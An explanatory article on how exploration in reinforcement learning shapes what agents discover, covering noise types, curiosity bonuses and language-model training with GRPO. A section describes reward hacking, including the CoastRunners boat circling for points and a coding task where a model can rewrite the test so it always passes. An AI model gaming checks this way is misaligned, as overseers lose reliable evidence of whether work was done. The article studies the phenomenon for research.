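# How Biased Exploration Shapes What Reinforcement Learning Agents Discover

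## What is exploration in reinforcement learning, and how can it be biased?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for what it did, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers have used the method for board games, video games and robots, and since 2022 for large language models. In supervised learning, someone supplies the right answer for every example, whereas a reinforcement learning agent receives only scores, and only for the actions it took.

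An agent explores when it tries something other than what currently looks best, in case it earns more reward. Textbooks usually present this as a trade-off, because exploring takes time that the agent could have spent on what already works. Exploration also determines what experience the agent learns from. If an agent never tries a strategy, whether good or harmful, no reward, however large, can teach it that strategy.

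### A robot arm and a microwave door

Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Driven Exploration*, trained a simulated robot arm to close a microwave door, a task simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. The agent is the software that moves the arm. At each moment it receives camera images and a written instruction, and it outputs an action, which is a small movement. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. At the end of the rollout, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the door is shut and 0 if it is not.

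When instructed to "close the microwave", the robot arm grasped a mug, carried it toward the microwave and stalled without touching the door. The policy had earlier practised a similar-looking task, putting a mug into the microwave and closing it, and apparently reverted to that task. Jiang and colleagues saw no successes before training. When every rollout scores 0, the scores provide no basis for preferring one rollout to another, and small random changes to the arm's movements mostly lead to other failures with the mug.

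They then changed the wording to "push on the microwave door until it shuts", and the same network, unchanged, pushed the door and sometimes closed it. Reinforcement learning could build on those occasional successes, and the arm reached near-perfect success in training. Random variation in the movements also eventually improved the arm's performance, but this happened later and levelled off at a lower success rate.

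### Discovery and reinforcement

Learning here involves two steps. The agent first discovers a behaviour by sampling it at least once, and the reward then reinforces the behaviour by making it more likely next time. The arm's problem was with discovery, since the reward for a closed door was correct and available throughout.

Discovery has simple arithmetic. Suppose that each rollout shows some behaviour with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one rollout misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that N rollouts all miss it is (1 − p)^N. So

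P(at least one discovery in N rollouts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance p of appearing in each rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once in N = 10,000 rollouts is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1 percent. With 10 million rollouts of the same agent, it is about 99.995 percent. When p is small, the chance is very nearly 1 − e^(−pN), so it depends almost entirely on the product pN. For this behaviour, it reaches 50 percent at about 693,000 rollouts. By the same formula, a behaviour that hasn't appeared in N rollouts could still have a p as high as roughly 3/N (at the usual 95 percent confidence). A thousand rollouts without a sighting therefore don't rule out a behaviour that occurs in three of every thousand.

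The formula holds p fixed, but p changes during training because every update shifts the policy's probabilities. Rewarding one behaviour can make another less likely before it has ever appeared, or more likely if the two have something in common. The result is therefore best read as the odds at the start of training.

### The exploration prior

An agent's exploration prior is the set of probabilities with which it tries different behaviours before reward has changed them, whatever their source. Robotics has a similar but narrower term, "behavioral prior", which *SFP* (2022) defines as a probability distribution over actions given the current state.

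With random noise, the oldest source, the agent occasionally takes a random action or samples from its action probabilities instead of taking the most likely action. An exploration bonus, extra reward for novelty or surprise, steers the agent toward whatever the bonus measures as new. The action space, the set of actions available to the agent, determines which behaviours are possible before the agent makes any choice. *Action Priors for Large Action Spaces in Robotics* (2021) describes an agent that drew its random actions only from those that a learned score rated as plausible. Adding an occasional wholly random action lowered the agent's success rate.

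Demonstrations can also bias exploration. *Parrot* (2020) uses successful trials on earlier tasks to learn how to turn random noise into useful actions, so that even an untrained agent tries sensible things instead of what the paper calls "meaningless" random behaviour. Pretraining on text has a similar effect at far greater scale, and *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) contrasts the "tremendous prior knowledge" of pretrained models with the policies of older embodied agents. The prompt is another source of bias, and one that is easy to change, as the microwave door example shows.

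A pretrained model's prior can strongly favour one strategy over others. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, grouped the solutions that Qwen2.5 language models produced and found five reasoning strategies that the models could reliably use when instructed. Without instruction, a model mostly used one of the five on a given problem and rarely tried the others. When a first batch of attempts had all failed, further attempts with the best alternative strategy solved more problems than the same number of attempts with the usual strategy or with unguided sampling.

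"Biased" exploration means uneven exploration, which can be useful. A robot arm that reaches for the door when someone mentions closing has a strong bias and is better off for it. No one could remove all bias, because evenness depends on what is counted. Choosing actions evenly, for example, can make outcomes very uneven. If an agent steps left or right on a fair coin flip ten times, all 1,024 sequences of steps are equally likely, but the agent ends up where it began about 25 percent of the time and ten steps to the right about 0.1 percent of the time.

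### Proxy reward, true reward and the boat that would not finish

So far, the reward has measured what the designer wanted, and the only difficulty was earning it. Often, though, designers cannot score exactly what they want, so they score something they can measure instead. The score used in training is called the proxy reward, while the true reward is the score that would measure what the designer wanted. Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, means earning high proxy reward without doing the intended task.

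The standard example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course, though most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

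DeepMind (2020) later classed the target points as a shaping reward, which is a reward given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Such shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning, roughly, that the designer assigns a value to every situation and rewards the agent only for the change in value as it moves. A boat that circles back to where it started would then gain no net reward from the lap. CoastRunners gave points for every lap, so circling was the best policy under the score.

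Clark and Amodei proposed three remedies. The agent could learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to complete the course. People could judge the agent's episodes or share control with it, and a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward in which finishing matters. They acknowledged that an agent trained this last way might learn from many racing games that leaving the road has minor consequences, then apply that lesson in a setting where the consequences are serious.

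The post correctly attributes the boat's behaviour to a faulty reward, but the boat also had to wander into the lagoon and hit those targets before the score could favour doing so. Demonstrations would also affect this exploration, because a boat that starts by copying human racers spends less time in lagoons. One game with one agent is not enough to show how much this protects an agent.

### How language models learn from reward

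Language models are trained in stages. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used more than 32 trillion tokens for this stage. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next, and teaches the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning then begins from whatever model exists at that point, called the starting model. This sequence keeps changing. DeepSeek now applies fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to separate specialist models for different domains, then distils them into one model.

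The terms from the robot arm example also apply to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the situation as the prompt plus everything written so far, the action as the next token, and the policy as the language model itself. A rollout is one full response, and reward typically comes only at its end. All the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a model that chose uniformly would write any particular ten-token sentence about once in 10^51 attempts, so the search would be hopeless without the bias from pretraining.

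A common algorithm for this stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and a checker scores every one, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. The algorithm then judges each answer against the rest of its group. Its advantage, the amount by which training pushes it up or down, is

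A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If one answer in 16 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful answer's advantage is about +3.87 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.26. If eight of the 16 succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1. A success is therefore reinforced more strongly when it is rare, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that prompts where only a few answers succeed can be the hardest and most instructive. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group's rewards. Many recipes add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, often the starting model.

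*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of a model named R1-Zero. At each of 10,400 steps, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. A general habit with a one-in-a-million chance per answer would have about a 99.5 percent chance of appearing at least once in such a run. A trick that works on only one question would have far fewer chances to appear, because the run passed over its questions about 1.6 times, giving each about 26 attempts on average. DeepSeek also chose a different exploration prior for R1-Zero by skipping supervised fine-tuning, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit exploration. The drawback was that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the main R1 model, DeepSeek put some human-style examples back in.

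A model usually has to succeed with a behavior more than once before reinforcement learning reinforces it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes it takes, using small language models they trained from scratch on text puzzles. A key usually opens a chest in these puzzles, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. After the key fails twice, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers wrote all the training games, so they could make the switch to the hammer as rare as they liked before applying GRPO.

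An agent can learn the switch from a group of attempts only if at least one of them switches and wins. They applied the discovery formula to each group, with N as the group size, and added up the results over the whole run to get the expected number of successful groups. When this number was about 10, the agent learned to switch in one run in ten. At about 35 it learned in half the runs, and at about 80 in nine out of ten. They caution that the figure of 35 is specific to that puzzle world and training recipe. The dependence on training budget probably applies more widely. When the training games showed the switch in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions, the agent never learned it on the standard budget, but it did in 15 of 20 runs with four or eight times as much.

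The same experiments suggest that an agent can learn a behaviour it never sampled in a particular situation if it discovers a more general habit in other situations. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a certain obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from its successes on other obstacles to try the other tool when the usual one fails.

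### Failing, solving and cheating

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding task that brings these pieces together. The model receives some numbers and a target, and must combine the numbers, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals the target. It can rewrite two files, one containing the problem and a blank for the answer, and the other containing the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. Khalifa and colleagues count an attempt as reward hacking when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

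Let the numbers be 3, 5 and 7 and the target 22. Three strategies are then open to the model:

| Strategy | What the model does | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Submits 3 + 5 + 7, which is 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Solve | Submits 3 × 5 + 7, which is 22 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheat | Changes the target to 15, or rewrites the test so that it always passes | 1 | 0 |

(A clumsy model could also find the right expression and break the test file, for a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Training would discourage that.)

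As an invented example, suppose the starting model's exploration prior leads it to solve the task in 5 percent of attempts, cheat in 0.1 percent and fail in the rest. A group of 16 attempts then has a 56 percent chance of containing at least one solution and a 1.6 percent chance of containing at least one cheat. A training step with 32 such groups has a 40 percent chance of including a cheat, and over ten steps that chance would exceed 99 percent if the model's probabilities didn't change. When only one attempt in a group passes, its advantage is +3.87 whether it solved the task or cheated. Solutions are initially fifty times as common as cheats entirely because of the exploration prior.

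## What does random noise find, and what does it miss?

Many agents rely on random noise alone to try anything new. Thrun (1992), in *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning*, called this undirected exploration, because the agent adds randomness without using any record of what it already knows. In directed exploration, the agent uses such a record and might prefer the actions it has taken least often or least recently, or those whose results it has predicted badly.

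In *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, Thrun and Moller compared three exploration strategies in a simulated room with an obstacle in the middle and two equally good routes around it. A collision sent the robot back to the start. Moving at random, the robot crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs, and the controller trained on that experience found neither route. When the robot nearly always took the action its model rated best, it crashed in about 11,000 of 15,000 runs and found one route. With directed exploration, the robot headed for places where its model was probably inaccurate, unless it predicted a collision. It crashed in about 4,000 of 15,000 runs and found both routes. Since the routes were equally good, a difference in reward can't explain why the robot found only one when it favored the action its model rated best.

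### A chain of twenty choices

Suppose an agent must choose correctly between left and right 20 times in a row to reach the only reward, and any wrong choice returns it to the start. An agent that flips a fair coin for each choice succeeds with probability (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. It needs about 727,000 tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once. With ten more choices, the probability of success on each try would fall to about one in a billion. A try that fails on the last choice scores 0, the same as one that fails on the first, so the agent can't tell from the score that it came close.

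An agent that records which option sent it back from each point never has to repeat a mistake. It makes at most one mistake per point, so it finishes by the 21st try, after no more than 230 steps.

Thrun proved that directed exploration avoids exponential learning times in various finite, deterministic worlds, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. An exponential learning time multiplies with each added situation, as it does for the coin-flipper. Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* gives similar bounds for worlds where chance also affects the results. With S situations and A actions, an agent that explores by random departures needs on the order of A^S explorations in some worlds, while the best directed methods need roughly S × A. No method can do much better than S × A in every world. For a chain with 20 situations and two actions,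 A^S is about a million and S × A is 40.

These are worst cases. Many tasks reward partial progress or have many solutions, and there random noise can be enough.

### Noise in a choice between listed actions

Epsilon-greedy is the most common form of random noise for agents that choose from a short list of actions, such as the buttons of a video game. At each step, the agent picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε (epsilon), and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest.

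With ε = 0.1 and four actions, exploration picks each action with probability 0.025 at each step. The agent takes its usual action 92.5 percent of the time, because the random pick is sometimes that action too, so it departs from its usual behaviour about seven or eight times in 100 steps. The probability of five particular departures in a row is 0.025^5, or about one in 102 million from any given starting point. The agent therefore tries small variations on its current strategy all the time, but it will almost never try a strategy that pays off only after five unfamiliar moves.

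*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) describes this as a "prior" in favour of what the current policy already tends to do. The 20-choice chain shows how strong this prior can be. If an untrained network happens to prefer the correct option at every point, epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 finishes the chain in 36 percent of tries. If the network happens to prefer the wrong option everywhere, the same noise finishes the chain in about one in 10^26 tries.

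Softmax sampling, also known as Boltzmann exploration, takes the agent's ratings into account. The probability of action a is

P(a) = e^(Q(a)/T) / (sum of e^(Q(b)/T) over all actions b),

where Q(a) is the agent's estimate of the action's value and T is the temperature. If three actions have estimated values of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Lowering T to 0.5 makes them 87, 12 and 2 percent, and a very high T makes them nearly equal. Softmax thus spends most of its trials on close rivals to the best action. This saves effort when the estimates are roughly right, but an action that the agent has badly underrated gets few chances to correct the error.

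Dabney and colleagues made a simple change to epsilon-greedy. When their agent explores, it picks a random action and repeats it for a random number of steps n, with probability proportional to 1/n². Most repeats are short, but a few are very long. If the 20-choice chain requires the same action throughout, an agent exploring this way from the start finishes at least once in 64 tries on average. If the correct action alternates between left and right, it finishes only about once in 13 billion tries, far less often than with coin flips. Repetition doesn't improve exploration in general, because it makes persistent sequences more likely at the expense of sequences that keep changing.

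Persistence often helped. In tests by Dabney and colleagues, the repeating agent learned better on all four small tasks with rare rewards, including a 23-by-23 grid with one reward across the room and a pole that a moving cart must swing upright. They also added the method to R2D2, a strong game-playing agent, and trained it on 57 Atari games for 30 billion frames. R2D2's median score rose from 16.4 to 17.8 times the human level, and its average shortfall on games where it trailed humans fell by about a quarter. A novelty bonus raised scores on some of the hardest games further but lowered the median to 11.1.

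Dabney and colleagues also expected their method to fail in some environments. Repeating an action for many steps wastes time when the agent is against a wall, and it is dangerous on a grid with mines that end the episode. It also works poorly in mazes that turn every few steps.

### Noise in continuous movement

A robot arm has no short list of actions. Its policy outputs numbers, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction, and the standard method adds a random number to each of them at every step:

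action = policy's output + σ × ε.

Here σ sets the size of the noise, and ε is a new draw from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Engineers call this white noise because each draw is independent of the last.

Independent draws mostly cancel out. After n steps the typical net displacement is σ√n, whereas a single draw that persisted for all n steps would give σn. With σ = 1 centimetre, 100 independent steps typically move the gripper 10 centimetres, and a persistent push typically moves it a metre. Ending up at least 50 centimetres to the right has a chance of about one in 3.5 million with independent noise and 31 percent with a persistent push. Any single step looks the same in both cases. (This assumes that the policy doesn't react. A policy that steers back after each nudge keeps the arm even closer to its usual path.)

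Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise lies between these extremes. Each new value keeps most of the previous one, moves slightly back toward zero and adds a fresh random push:

new value = old value − θ × dt × old value + σ × √dt × ε.

With the common settings θ = 0.15 and dt = 0.01, each noise value keeps 99.85 percent of the previous one, so a push to one side takes about 460 steps to fade by half.

Coloured noise makes the persistence adjustable. A program draws a whole sequence of white noise, splits it into waves of different frequencies, strengthens the slow waves relative to the fast ones and adds them back together. The power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β, where β is 0 for white noise, 1 for pink noise and 2 for red noise. A higher β produces longer drifts in one direction.

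López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, measured how a simulated robot arm moved when driven only by noise of different colours. Over 50-step episodes, the gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 centimetres with white noise, 47.0 with pink and 61.4 with red. The movements also became much smoother.

An agent can also explore by adding small random numbers to its network's parameters before a rollout, then running the altered network without further noise. Whenever the agent meets the same situation during that rollout, it takes the same unusual action. According to *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, this method usually requires fundamental changes to the algorithm and is harder to tune in networks with many parameters. State-dependent exploration is a compromise that adds noise to the agent's actions, using a random function of the situation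 that stays fixed during an episode.

### Does reaching farther help an agent learn?

The type of noise clearly matters in Mountain Car. A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Using force brings a small penalty, and reaching the top brings a reward of 100. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022), in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first drove the car with noise alone. The average returns were almost identical, at −30.2 for Gaussian noise and −30.4 for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise. But when they trained agents with each type, the agents with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise solved the task and those with Gaussian noise failed. An agent that never reaches the top learns only that force is penalized, so its best policy is to sit still for a return of 0.

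Mountain Car was unusual among the tasks that Hollenstein and colleagues tried. In most of them, noise that made the agent explore more widely was associated with worse performance, and it could ruin learning for a simulated one-legged hopper. Reducing the noise during training generally helped.

Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues (2023) make the case for a moderate amount of persistence in *Pink Noise Is All You Need*. They tested coloured noise with two popular algorithms, SAC and MPO, on a wide range of simulated control tasks, and pink noise significantly outperformed both white and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise. According to López and Cruz's summary, pink noise did about as well as choosing the best fixed colour for each task.

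Later work has weakened the idea of one best colour. *Colored Noise in PPO* (Hollenstein, Martius and Piater, 2023) tested eight noise settings on 16 tasks using PPO, which learns from rollouts of its current policy, whereas SAC and MPO can learn from stored experience. A colour halfway between white and pink (β = 0.5) matched the best setting on 11 tasks, while white noise did so on eight and pink on seven. White was the best colour for six tasks, and red was best for steering a point through a maze.

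*Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (López, Ernst and colleagues, June 2026) compared several types of noise on 12 tasks. The colour of one type changed during training, following a pattern the team had measured in babies' movements. Moderately persistent noise again did best on average, and red and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise did worst. Fixed moderate colours beat white noise with the SAC algorithm but not with TD3. In a separate simulation of random paths across a square, paths driven by white noise stayed near the centre, while those driven by red noise got stuck at the edges. A larger square would have suited red noise better.

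In November, López and Cruz followed with 6,000 SAC training runs on four robot tasks. Pink and red noise sped up learning on average, but most of the gain came from the simplest task, moving the gripper to a target. On that task, the success rate averaged over training was 0.67 with pink noise and 0.55 with white. When the robot also had to pick up a block, agents learned significantly more slowly with 15 of the 48 coloured-noise strategies than with white noise. López and Cruz suggest that persistent noise can hold the gripper open or closed for too long, making a successful grasp harder to discover. State-dependent exploration did worst overall, and no strategy achieved a significantly better final success rate than white noise.

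Persistent noise helps when the reward lies far from the agent's current behaviour and sustained movement leads there, but it makes the agent overshoot when success depends on a delicate adjustment.

### The action space has a bias of its own

The coin-flip walk described earlier favoured neither side, but random choices can drift in one direction when more actions lead that way. Suppose three buttons move an agent one step left and one moves it one step right. If the agent presses buttons at random, it moves half a step left per press on average, so after 100 presses it is about 50 steps to the left. Dabney and colleagues list this kind of drift among the problems for their method, but it affects any agent that chooses uniformly from such a list.

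How long each action lasts also affects what random exploration finds. Many game-playing agents use frame-skip, which repeats each chosen action for several frames. An agent that chooses randomly among four buttons at every frame will hold a given button for 20 frames about once in a trillion attempts. If each choice lasts four frames, the agent needs only five matching choices, and the odds improve to one in 1,024. But the agent can no longer change buttons within a four-frame block, so it can't discover a trick that requires doing so, however large the reward.

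Limits on the size of an action also bias exploration. Motors have a maximum force, and programs usually reduce any noise that exceeds it to that maximum. On a scale from −1 to 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 hits a limit about 5 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 1.7, the largest that Hollenstein and colleagues tested in their 2022 comparison, it hits a limit about 56 percent of the time. The robot then spends much of its time pushing as hard as it can in one direction or the other, even though the original noise was centred on zero.

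Engineers call a policy that uses only extreme actions "bang-bang" control. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), such policies performed about as well as Gaussian policies and explored more widely. A penalty on large actions can reduce exploration in a Gaussian policy, because the agent can reduce the penalty by making smaller movements before it has found any reward large enough to justify larger ones. Bang-bang policies kept exploring under such a penalty because they could not make small movements, but this limited their final performance.

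### When early experience outweighs later evidence

The first data an agent collects can keep influencing it long after it has better data. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. The agent trained repeatedly on past steps stored in a replay buffer. After the agent had taken 100 steps, the researchers updated its network 100,000 times on those steps alone, then let normal training resume. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million more steps.

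An agent trained in a milder, more realistic way, with nine updates per step, also performed poorly. However, a fresh network given that agent's stored experience quickly learned to run well. The failing agent had already collected the data it needed, but its network could no longer make good use of it, so more exploration noise would not have addressed the main problem.

The two can still make each other worse, because an agent that learns badly goes on to collect worse data. Nikishin and colleagues broke this cycle by periodically resetting some or all of the network to random values while keeping the stored experience. On 26 Atari games with little training data, resetting only the final layer raised a typical score from 38% to 48% of the human level.

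They attributed the problem to overfitting, meaning that the network had fitted its early data too closely. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how more recent research has moved toward measurable causes inside the network, such as units that stop responding and parameters that grow too large. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. GRPO trains mostly on newly generated answers, so it lacks the large store of old experience that made the robot's case so severe.

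### What temperature does for a language model

A language model explores by softmax sampling over tokens. A token with probability p at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to p^(1/T) at temperature T. Probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent become 70, 22 and 7 percent at temperature 2, and 99, 1 and 0.01 percent at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so all 16 answers in a GRPO group would be essentially identical and the model would have nothing to learn from.

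Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, and it applies equally to every choice in an answer. Most of those choices have little to do with strategy. At a higher temperature, a model may write "so" instead of "therefore", rename a variable or reorder two steps, and still solve the problem the same way. Sixteen differently worded answers can all use the same strategy, and the Qwen2.5 models described earlier mostly kept to one strategy per problem.

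Some tokens affect the rest of a language model's output more than others. A single unlikely token can lead the model to open with "Suppose the opposite is true", which commits it to a proof by contradiction. Language models therefore have a source of persistence that white noise in a robot arm lacks. A higher temperature makes such openings more common, but it also causes more mistakes in the text that follows.

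Raising the temperature can backfire, as an invented example shows. Suppose one early token decides the strategy, and the rare strategy has a 1 percent chance of being chosen. The answer then needs 500 more tokens, each with a 0.1 percent chance of an error that ruins it. At temperature 1, the model chooses the rare strategy and completes it without an error in about 0.6 percent of answers. At temperature 1.5, it chooses the rare strategy more than four times as often, in 4.5 percent of answers. But the chance of an error at each token rises to about 1 percent, and fewer than one answer in a hundred gets through all 500 tokens without one. The model now completes the rare strategy in only 0.03 percent of answers, so it is rewarded for that strategy about a twentieth as often as before.

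## What does curiosity find, and how does it distort the result?

Random noise gives an agent no reason to prefer a place it has never seen to one it has visited a thousand times. Directed exploration supplies a reason, usually an exploration bonus on top of the reward for the task. Researchers often call this bonus curiosity or intrinsic reward. At each step the agent trains on

total reward = task reward + β × bonus,

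where β sets how much novelty is worth. The methods differ mainly in what they count as new.

### Counting visits

The simplest definition counts visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in situation s, a common bonus is β/√N(s). With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. The square root comes from statistics, where the error in an average of N measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus roughly tracks how much the agent still has to learn about that situation.

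Upper confidence bounds apply the same idea to a repeated choice among a few options, such as which of several adverts to show. At round t, the agent picks the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried that option. Suppose that after 100 rounds option A has averaged 0.6 over 90 tries and option B has averaged 0.3 over 10. Their scores are 0.92 and 1.26, so the agent tries B. If B keeps averaging 0.3, the agent returns to A after 15 more tries. The bonus affects only the choice and never enters the averages, so it can't make B look better than it is. Most methods for neural-network agents instead pay the bonus as reward, which mixes it into the agent's estimates of how good each action is.

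Counting breaks down when an agent sees images, because exactly the same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the counter with a model that gives each screen a probability. They compared the probability before (ρ) and after (ρ′) the model had seen the screen once more:

pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

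If a screen's probability rises from 2 percent to 2.97 percent, its pseudo-count is about 2. A familiar screen's probability barely changes, so its pseudo-count is high and its bonus is small.

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of traps, where an agent must do many things right before it scores at all. Most earlier agents had averaged scores close to zero. With the bonus, an agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level consistently within 50 million frames.

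A count-based bonus rewards an agent for reaching rarely visited states, whether or not they are relevant to the task. A room with ten movable chairs has far more distinguishable arrangements than an empty corridor, so the agent can get more reward by rearranging chairs than by walking down the corridor to the goal.

### Rewarding surprise

Another family of methods uses a second network to predict what will happen next and gives the agent a bonus equal to the size of the prediction error. This error tends to be large in unfamiliar places and to shrink with experience. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, explained why predicting raw images is a poor choice. No model can predict where every leaf will be in a breeze, so the agent could keep receiving a bonus for watching a tree.

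Their solution was to train a network to look at two successive images and work out which action the agent had taken between them. The features φ that this network learns mostly describe things the agent can affect, so the leaves drop out. Another network then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and the agent receives

bonus = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(next) − actual φ(next)‖²,

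where η is a scaling factor. With this bonus and no reward from the game, an agent got through a large part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. Agents using Pathak and colleagues' features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 percent of the Atari games. In Breakout, curiosity favoured keeping the ball in play, because every brick the ball hits makes the pattern of bricks less familiar, while losing the last life brings back the wall the agent has seen many times. When curiosity drove both players in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

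Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity did well because game designers tend to put new things where players will find them as they progress. In some games, however, curiosity did worse than random play.

### The noisy television

In one thought experiment, an agent rewarded for prediction errors finds a television showing static. No model can predict the next frame, so the error never falls, and the agent gets the most reward by staying to watch. Burda and colleagues built a version of this in a nine-room maze with a single reward at the goal, the room farthest from the start. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the goal, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

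Features that ignore moving leaves give little protection against a noisy TV that the agent controls with a remote. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that these features filter out noise the agent can't affect, but with a remote control, the agent's own action causes the noise.

An agent can fall into the same trap without a television. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that ended up moving back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The version of the game it used sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near the boundary the agent couldn't predict which room its next step would leave it in. It could earn a bonus from that uncertainty indefinitely.

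Their alternative, random network distillation, starts with a network that has random weights and never changes. It turns each image x into a list of numbers, f(x). A second network, f̂, learns to imitate it on the images the agent has seen, and the bonus is

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

Since f always gives the same output for the same image, its output has no randomness to predict, and the prediction error mostly reflects how few similar images the agent has seen. Agents given this error as a bonus scored an average of 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 with no bonus and 400 with a bonus for failing to predict the next image's features. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

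Once these agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often began doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or slipping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest they did this because such moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience. The agents also seldom tried plans that required patience. To finish the first level, a player must save two of the level's four keys for the last two doors and give up the quick reward for opening nearer ones. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for that loss.

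### Paying for knowledge

An agent can be surprised without learning anything. Information gain measures the learning directly. The agent gives each hypothesis h about its world a probability, q(h) before an observation and p(h) after it, and receives

information gain = sum over h of p(h) × log₂(p(h)/q(h)).

Tossing a coin known to be fair yields one bit of surprise every time but no information gain, because no belief about the coin changes. Opening a box that is equally likely to hold a red or a blue ball yields one bit of information gain the first time and none after that.

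Exact information gain is usually impractical to compute for complex models. A related method rewards learning progress, meaning improvement in the agent's predictions. An agent watching static can't keep improving its predictions for long, so the reward doesn't last. In the version from *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), the bonus faded as an agent ran out of new things to learn, then jumped when the agent entered an unseen region after about 20 million steps.

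*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves how far these bonuses can diverge. In its example, a machine's alarm will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice either to play with a display of random digits and colours or to inspect the machine, which leaves the display off but reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. The display follows known rules, so the agent can learn nothing from it.

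Every optimal policy under a surprise bonus skips the inspection, as does every optimal policy under a particular count bonus if the agent collects it over at least 64 steps. Empowerment, a reward for being able to influence what happens next, also favours skipping it. Information gain favours inspection when the agent values later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. If the agent values them equally over unlimited time, information gain favours neither choice, because waiting for the alarm eventually yields the same expected total. These proofs apply to optimal policies, which a trained agent may not find.

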